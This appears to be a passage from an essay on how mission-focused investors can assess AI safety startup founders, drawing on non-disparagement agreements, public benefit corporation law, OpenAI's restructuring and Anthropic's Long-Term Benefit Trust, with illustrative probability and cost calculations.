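Research on venture investors has the same gap. In *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) ran a randomised experiment on AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors, and varied which facts about a startup each investor could see. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to the company's progress or to who else was investing. An earlier version of the paper (2014) reports that the experiment covered 4,500 investors and nearly 17,000 emails. The least experienced investors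 responded to all three kinds of information, including the names of existing backers, so newcomers to safety investing may be the most likely to follow someone else's endorsement.

Bernstein and his co-authors concluded that investing on the strength of the team is rational. Investors with expertise in a startup's field could judge the idea for themselves, but they cared about the team as much as other investors did. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that this probably means investors care about the team's ability to carry out the idea. The 885 venture capitalists whom Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020) ranked the team above the product or technology. So venture investors have good reasons to study founders closely, but they are mostly looking for competence.

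Evidence about who stays in safety work is much rougher. Kidd estimates that about 80% of MATS alumni work on AI safety and about 2% work on capabilities at frontier labs. That suggests people who train in safety research mostly stay in the field, at least in the first few years. But the estimate is the programme's own, and the 80% includes the 22% of alumni who have safety jobs at for-profit companies. Anyone who regards those jobs as safety-washing would put the share at 58%.

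About a tenth of the alumni have founded something, but Kidd doesn't give separate figures for what they did next. He has suggested a study to follow people from several training programmes over time and compare the results. If it recorded what each founder had published, given up and said in public before starting a company, investors could replace the invented percentages in the Bayes example with real ones.

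### What former colleagues can't say

A former colleague who gives a reference may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, like the one Goodfire's default paperwork once contained, and may therefore leave out criticism without the investor noticing.

Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements in Vox in May 2024. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that they barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that hundreds of former staff were silenced this way and reports that many current employees didn't know about it.

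Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz quotes an exception for cases where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. People with the bargaining power to get that promise were probably senior, and so may know the most.

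Anthropic had also used such terms, by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. One of its co-founders said in 2024 that the company had never tied them to shares, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He said some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. Habryka disputed this, saying the agreements he knew of had plainly required secrecy.

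Small startups often adopt non-disparagement clauses without much thought, because standard severance templates include them. A company typically offers severance pay to people it dismisses on condition that they don't criticise it, so the former employees with the most to complain about are the most likely to have agreed to stay silent.

Non-disparagement agreements can make a reference call much less informative. Suppose 60% of founders stay on mission, and a former employee who is free to speak would have nothing bad to report about 90% of those who do and 50% of those who don't. A clean reference then raises the chance that a founder will stay on mission from 60% to 73%. If half of all former employees have signed an agreement and would say nothing bad in any case, a clean reference raises the chance only to 66%. If all of them have signed, the chance stays at 60%.

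Asking referees whether they have signed a non-disparagement agreement is unreliable, because the agreement may forbid an honest answer. But someone who hasn't signed can always say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrows this idea from internet companies that publish a notice saying they have received no secret government warrant, and take it down if they receive one. An investor can ask every referee to confirm in writing that they are free to criticise the founder. A few will refuse out of ordinary caution, so one refusal proves little, but if four out of five won't confirm it, the investor should stop treating their praise as evidence.

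The founder can also solve the problem by releasing former staff in writing before the calls begin. The founder gives up almost nothing by doing this if those people have nothing damaging to say. The investor should then choose whom to call from a full list of former employees, including anyone the company dismissed, rather than from the three names the founder suggests.

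## Do governance commitments and investor terms hold a founder to the mission?

Founders can bind a company to its purpose through its legal form, its voting shares or a contract with an investor. An investor needs to know what accepting each device shows about a founder, and what the device will prevent if the founder, the board or new owners later want to depart from that purpose. A device can do one without the other. For example, a law that forced every AI company to have a safety committee might prevent some harm, but obeying it would reveal nothing about the founders.

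### When a commitment separates founders

A commitment separates founders who are committed to safety from those who aren't if the benefit of passing the investor's screen is greater than what the first group would lose by making it, but less than what the second group would lose. That benefit is usually smaller than the cheque, because it is only the founder's gain over the next-best offer.

Suppose passing the investor's screen is worth $500,000 to any founder, and the investor is considering two demands. The first is that the founder register the company as a public benefit corporation. The legal work might cost $5,000, and an uncommitted founder might expect another $15,000 of trouble from reporting on a purpose they don't care about. The second is that the founder give a majority of board seats to independent directors, who could replace the founder. Slower decisions and the risk of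 being fired by mistake might cost any founder $200,000. An uncommitted founder also sees a 30% chance that the board will block a capabilities contract worth $5 million to them, which adds an expected cost of $1.5 million.

| Demand | Cost to a committed founder | Cost to an uncommitted founder | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a PBC | $5,000 | $20,000 | Both |
| Give up control of the board | $200,000 | $1.7 million | Only the committed founder |

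In practice, accepting a term doesn't perfectly separate founders who would stay on mission from those who wouldn't. Suppose 60% of founders would stay on mission. If 95% of those founders and 90% of the rest would accept PBC status, a founder's acceptance raises the investor's estimate of the chance that the founder will stay on mission from 60% to only 61%. If 90% of the founders who would stay on mission but only 20% of the rest would accept an independent board, acceptance raises the estimate to 87%.

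Requiring an independent board no longer separates committed founders from uncommitted ones if the numbers change. If the investor's terms are generous enough to make passing the screen worth $2 million, the uncommitted founder also accepts the board. If passing is worth only $100,000, even the committed founder refuses. An uncommitted founder who sees a 90% chance of getting around the board expects to lose only $350,000, and so signs.

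This test also misses founders who change later. A founder who sincerely expects to stay on mission might estimate that the terms will cost $200,000, accept them, and two years later be tempted by a $5 million contract that conflicts with the mission. The investor could not have learned this from the founder's signature, but the board can still refuse the contract if it has kept its power to do so.

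### Public benefit status and founder control

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic's pre-listing *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets. Directors who are informed and have no personal stake meet the duty as long as at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. A board could therefore sell a safety tool to be used in training more capable models, record that it had considered the public, and very probably be safe in court.

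Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not the people a PBC is meant to benefit. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic, 2% was worth about $35 billion after the first day of trading, so the $2 million threshold applies. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but it needn't publish the report.

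PBC status is fairly easy to drop. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020. Now the board proposes the change and a simple majority of the voting shares approves it, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority. Investors who control the board and most of the votes can then remove the status against the founder's wishes. A founder who writes an 80% threshold into the charter at the start shows more commitment than one who only registers as a PBC.

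The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary companies already have most of the freedom that a PBC offers. They can defend safety spending as good for long-term value, courts rarely second-guess them, and shareholders can agree in advance not to sue. If Weiss is right, PBC status gives a little extra protection to directors who want to put safety first, but doesn't make reluctant directors do so. It may also lower a company's share price slightly, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because of it.

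B Corp certification, which people often confuse with PBC status, comes from B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses how companies treat workers, customers and the environment. A company can let its certification lapse. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its certification in 2017 rather than change its legal form to meet B Lab's rules. Certification is probably a poor use of a safety founder's time, because B Lab didn't design its standards around catastrophic risks from AI.

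Founders can also keep most of the votes for themselves. Nearly all founders would like this, so an investor learns nothing about commitment from a founder who asks for it. It is also common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Voting control prevents later investors from forcing a committed founder away from the mission, as at Conjecture, but it equally protects a founder who is no longer committed.

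### How OpenAI built its controls and then changed them

By 2019 OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, had raised far less than the $1 billion it wanted. *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview with an expert on nonprofit law, describes how OpenAI then restructured to take investment. It set up a partnership owned by the nonprofit, employees and early investors, and, below it, an operating company in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit controlled both. Its board could fire the chief executive and had a legal duty to pursue the charitable purpose. In the operating company's agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

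OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, later investors might get a lower cap, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

A cap that high makes no difference to most companies, because few grow so much. It can also give whoever owns the profits above the cap a reason to take risks in order to far exceed it. Suppose investors put in $1 billion, so their cap is $100 billion, and the nonprofit gets everything above that. A cautious plan is certain to return $80 billion, all of it to the investors. A reckless plan has a 10% chance of returning $500 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The reckless plan is worth less on average, $50 billion against $80 billion, but it raises the nonprofit's expected share from nothing to $40 billion and cuts the investors' from $80 billion to $10 billion.

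OpenAI's directors weren't supposed to maximise the nonprofit's income, so this incentive may have been weak for them. It would be stronger for a founder who believed that the money above the cap would do enormous good. Weiss worries that a cap could make investors less willing to give up profit today for safety measures that pay off later, because they gain less from future growth. A cap also has little effect on investors who mainly want something other than investment returns, such as early access to the technology or a customer for their computing services.

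Three days after the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced that it would hire him. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a letter in which nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Chan Loui points out that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit business, which left few people to defend the nonprofit. The board still had the legal right to refuse, but it might then have controlled a company with few employees.

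By late 2024, investors valued the business at $157 billion, while the nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022. OpenAI now wanted to give the nonprofit a minority stake in exchange for its control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps. Chan Loui agreed with her interviewer that no sum could really replace the power to direct a company that might build AGI, but she thought the nonprofit couldn't achieve its purpose without more outside money. In April 2025, AI researchers, lawyers and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan.

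OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in a restructuring completed in October 2025. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above those caps for about 26% of the PBC's shares.

The attorneys general could press for changes because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. A nonprofit parent therefore has an outside enforcer, which a PBC lacks. This probably helps less at a small startup, where officials are unlikely to notice a change of purpose unless somebody complains. But an investor can learn a lot about a founder from their acceptance of a nonprofit parent, because that structure makes it much harder to sell the company for personal gain.

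### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave power over its board to a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim instead of holding property for named people. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

People disagree about how much power the trust has in practice. An Anthropic employee has defended it as a backstop against the company gradually giving shareholders more weight. They argued that nobody can take away the trust's right to a board majority without its consent, and that trustees see reports on a model's dangers and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. A critic accepted that the trust had strong legal power but suspected that Anthropic's leaders heavily influenced whom it appointed. The trustees worked part time, had been slow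 to fill seats, and had chosen directors without much expertise in AI safety.

The critic also suggested remedies. The trustees could hire their own staff, and a safety researcher whom Anthropic couldn't fire could report to them directly. Dario Amodei could tell employees that he wouldn't manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him. He would give up little by saying this if he meant it, and it would make it harder for him to rally staff the way Altman's supporters had.

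Events in 2026 supported some of the critic's concerns. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust was entitled to four of seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that this trustee had been lenient, but anyone who might later want a job at the company is not fully independent of it. The trust was also in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with that decision.

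*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes Anthropic's trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both descriptions can be right, because the trustees act mainly through the directors they choose. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

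When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders gained formal power of their own. They jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote fills three of the seven board seats. The trust still fills the other four, although one of those appointments needs further approval. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share will lapse once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

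The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees support them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees could overrule the trust together. Three weeks earlier, loops had found no such route in the charter then in force, and presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in its unpublished agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's, when the staff side with the chief executive. But employees could also refuse to support the founders, which would give them a formal check that OpenAI's staff never had.

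Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, which gives them some protection from management. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that they must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies in which one shareholder controls the board. Anthropic qualified for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and this allowed Amodei to join the committee.

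Anthropic's four current trustees have between them run a global health organisation, a national security think tank, the Federal Reserve and Harvard's science division. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. They are well qualified to notice a conflict of interest or a badly run company, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them whether a model was deceiving its testers.

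### The case against special structures

Weiss uses the term "Aligned Structuring" for arrangements that divide a startup's control and profits so that its leaders put the public interest first. To be good policy, these arrangements must change what the company does without driving away so much money and talent that the public ends up worse off. Weiss argues that the best-known versions struggle to meet either requirement.

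The first problem is informal control. A board with full legal power may still depend on people who can withdraw money, computers or skilled staff. This could happen with Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon and Google own large stakes that carry no ordinary votes, and several chipmakers bought similar shares alongside the listing. But Zinner notes that suppliers also have contracts governing when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these contracts to press Anthropic on safety, but directors who wanted to slow down would have to explain how the company would pay its bills.

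The second problem is competence. Companies can release unsafe products by mistake as well as out of greed. Independent directors know less about the product than the founders do, so even a director who cares only about safety may approve the wrong test.

In a summary on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog, Weiss adds that these structures would have greater drawbacks for smaller companies. A founder whom outsiders can replace may put less effort into research, and employees with capped shares may go elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept these risks because investors and engineers badly wanted to back them or work for them. Weiss suggests that such structures may advertise a commitment to safety rather than enforce it. But the argument is mostly theoretical, because two companies are too few to generalise from.

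Weiss shows convincingly that a governance structure can't keep a company safe by itself. An investor may still want to ask for one, because the burden it imposes can deter uncommitted founders at the start, even if the structure weakens later. But founders can also learn of this weakness, and those who expect to get round a trust or an independent board won't consider it much of a burden. Structures that are easy to escape are therefore also worse at separating committed founders from uncommitted ones.

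Weiss proposes looking beyond a company's legal form to how power is actually divided. An investor could ask the founder to name everyone who could halt the company's work within a month by withdrawing money, computing power or staff, and then compare those names with the list of directors. If one frontier lab supplies 70% of a startup's revenue, the startup is unlikely to settle a dispute with that lab by citing the mission clause in its charter. Independent directors would also need someone who can explain the technology and doesn't report to the founder.

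Fan and Nguyen think the unusual structures at leading AI startups are full of conflicts of interest, and propose that corporate law should require a board-level AI safety committee. Unlike with a voluntary scheme, a founder couldn't drop the committee when it became inconvenient, and investors couldn't avoid it by choosing a rival startup. But whoever picks the directors would still largely decide who sits on it. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

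A board committee that can delay a product and pay for its own tests could prevent much more harm than one that only reads management's reports. Until a law requires such a committee, a founder who voluntarily sets up a strong one and puts a known critic on it gives an investor good evidence of commitment to safety. A two-person startup's board is likely too small to form a committee, but the startup could give an outside technical adviser the right to take objections directly to every investor.

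### Terms an investor can ask for

Investors can also write conditions into their own agreements, which is quicker than setting up a trust and lets them specify the exact behaviour they are worried about.

| Term | What a founder shows by accepting | What it can prevent | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged payments | Confidence in meeting the safety milestones | Drift while money is still owed | The last payment, or a better offer |
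| Information rights | Willingness to let someone check | Nothing directly, but the investor finds out sooner | A new agreement at a later round |
| Consent rights | A lot, if they cover a deal an uncommitted founder would want | The acts on the list | Pressure from later investors to waive them |
| Side letter | Depends on what it promises | Breaches that the investor can detect and prove | Its own expiry terms, or a later round |
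| Board seat | Willingness to face regular questions | Little with one vote, unless other directors agree | A reshuffle of the board |

Staged payments protect the mission only if the milestones are about safety. An investor might pay $100,000 now and $200,000 after outsiders have tested the startup's monitor and published the results. That would influence most founders, but a customer's $3 million offer for something else would outweigh it. AMD used staged payments for a commercial purpose when it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. According to Zinner, AMD paid $2.5 billion early, at the time of the listing, so half the money no longer depended on those milestones.

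Information rights could require a founder to send yearly updates to the written facts about staff and customers that the investor asked for before investing. This might take a committed founder an afternoon each year. A founder could later send vague answers or none, but that would itself be a warning. The agreement should also specify who else the investor may tell, because an investor who finds the company drifting from its mission can't do much about it if they have to keep it confidential.

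A consent right lets the investor veto specific acts. "Abandoning the mission" is too vague to veto, because the founder can always argue that the new plan serves the mission. A workable list might cover dropping public benefit corporation status, selling the company to a frontier lab, and letting a customer train models against the company's monitor. An uncommitted founder would give up valuable options by agreeing to these vetoes, while a committed founder might never want to do anything they block.

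A side letter is a separate contract between one investor and the company. It suits investors who hold SAFEs and so have no vote yet, but it can be hard to enforce. If the company breaks its promise by taking a lucrative capabilities contract, the investment may rise in value, so a court would have little financial loss to compensate. The two sides could agree in advance that the company must tell its staff and all its shareholders about any breach. They could also agree on a sum the company would pay to a safety charity, but courts may refuse to enforce an amount that looks like a punishment.

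A board seat gives the investor better information than any report, but one director out of five can lose every vote. A director owes duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the fund that chose them. At an ordinary company, a director who opposed a profitable contract purely because it was bad for the world would be in an awkward legal position. At a PBC, the same director could make that argument openly, so PBC status is more useful to an investor who also has a seat. The founder who blamed their company's drift on not having a board would probably add that the seat has to be filled before the company has customers.

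### What $100,000 buys

Most early mission-focused investments are too small to support a board seat or much of a veto. The Safe AI Fund's $100,000, for example, buys 1% of a company if it converts at the $10 million cap. If the company then sells 20% of itself to new investors in each of two later rounds, the fund's share falls to 0.64% (1% × 0.8 × 0.8).

That is well below the 2% that shareholders of a private PBC need to sue over its purpose. To hold 2% after both rounds, an investor would have to start with 3.125%, which costs $312,500 at the same cap. An investor whose SAFE hasn't converted can't sue as a shareholder.

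The investor could instead buy enough in each new round to stay at 1%. If the first round values the company at $20 million including the new money, and the second at $80 million, the investor pays another $40,000 and then $160,000. Keeping the 1% stake therefore costs twice as much as buying it did, and the investor still can't outvote anyone.

Contract rights don't shrink in the same way, because a veto is as strong for an owner of 0.64% as for an owner of 20%. But investors can lose these rights. Fan and Nguyen describe how, when a startup falls behind its plans, new investors may insist that earlier ones give up their preferred shares, which carry special rights, and accept a new board. The company is then short of cash and likely to be considering customers it once refused, so the investor may lose the veto just when the founder is most tempted to accept them.

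### Why founders and later investors refuse these terms

Mission terms may deter committed founders who can get the same money from an ordinary venture fund without them. The independent board in the first example costs a committed founder $200,000 and an uncommitted one $1.7 million. Before counting that cost, a talented, committed founder with a rival offer might gain only $50,000 by choosing the mission-focused investor, and so would decline. An uncommitted founder whose company would otherwise close might gain $2 million, and so would accept. Strict terms can therefore select for founders who lack other offers as well as for committed ones. An investor can partly correct for this by asking what other offers a founder has and giving more weight to acceptance from a founder with good alternatives.

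Committed founders may also have good reasons to refuse such terms. A fund that thinks interpretability is the only useful safety work might veto a sensible move into monitoring. Someone who has spent ten years on a problem may reasonably not want a part-time director to be able to overrule them. Founders can also judge from the terms whether an investor understands their work, and poorly chosen terms will put off the committed founders the investor wants to attract.

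Later investors worry that a mission-focused early investor will use its veto to demand money. If another company offers $100 million for the startup, the early investor's 0.64% is worth $640,000, but its veto could stop everyone else from receiving the other $99 million or so. Even if the early investor would never demand money for its consent, a new investor can't be sure of that. Unusual terms also take lawyers' time, and a busy fund may choose a company with standard documents instead. Many new investors will ask for the veto to be removed before they invest. If the startup has six weeks of cash left, the early investor then has to choose between waiving the veto and letting the company fail. Weiss expects even well-meaning directors to give way under that kind of pressure.

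Investors can make such terms easier to accept by keeping them narrow. A veto over sales to frontier labs, for example, still leaves a founder hundreds of other potential buyers. The investor could also give the veto to two independent directors, who wouldn't profit from delaying a sale, or agree that it ends after five years. If several mission-focused funds used the same one-page list of terms, later investors and their lawyers would soon become familiar with it, and a founder couldn't avoid the terms by going to another of those funds.
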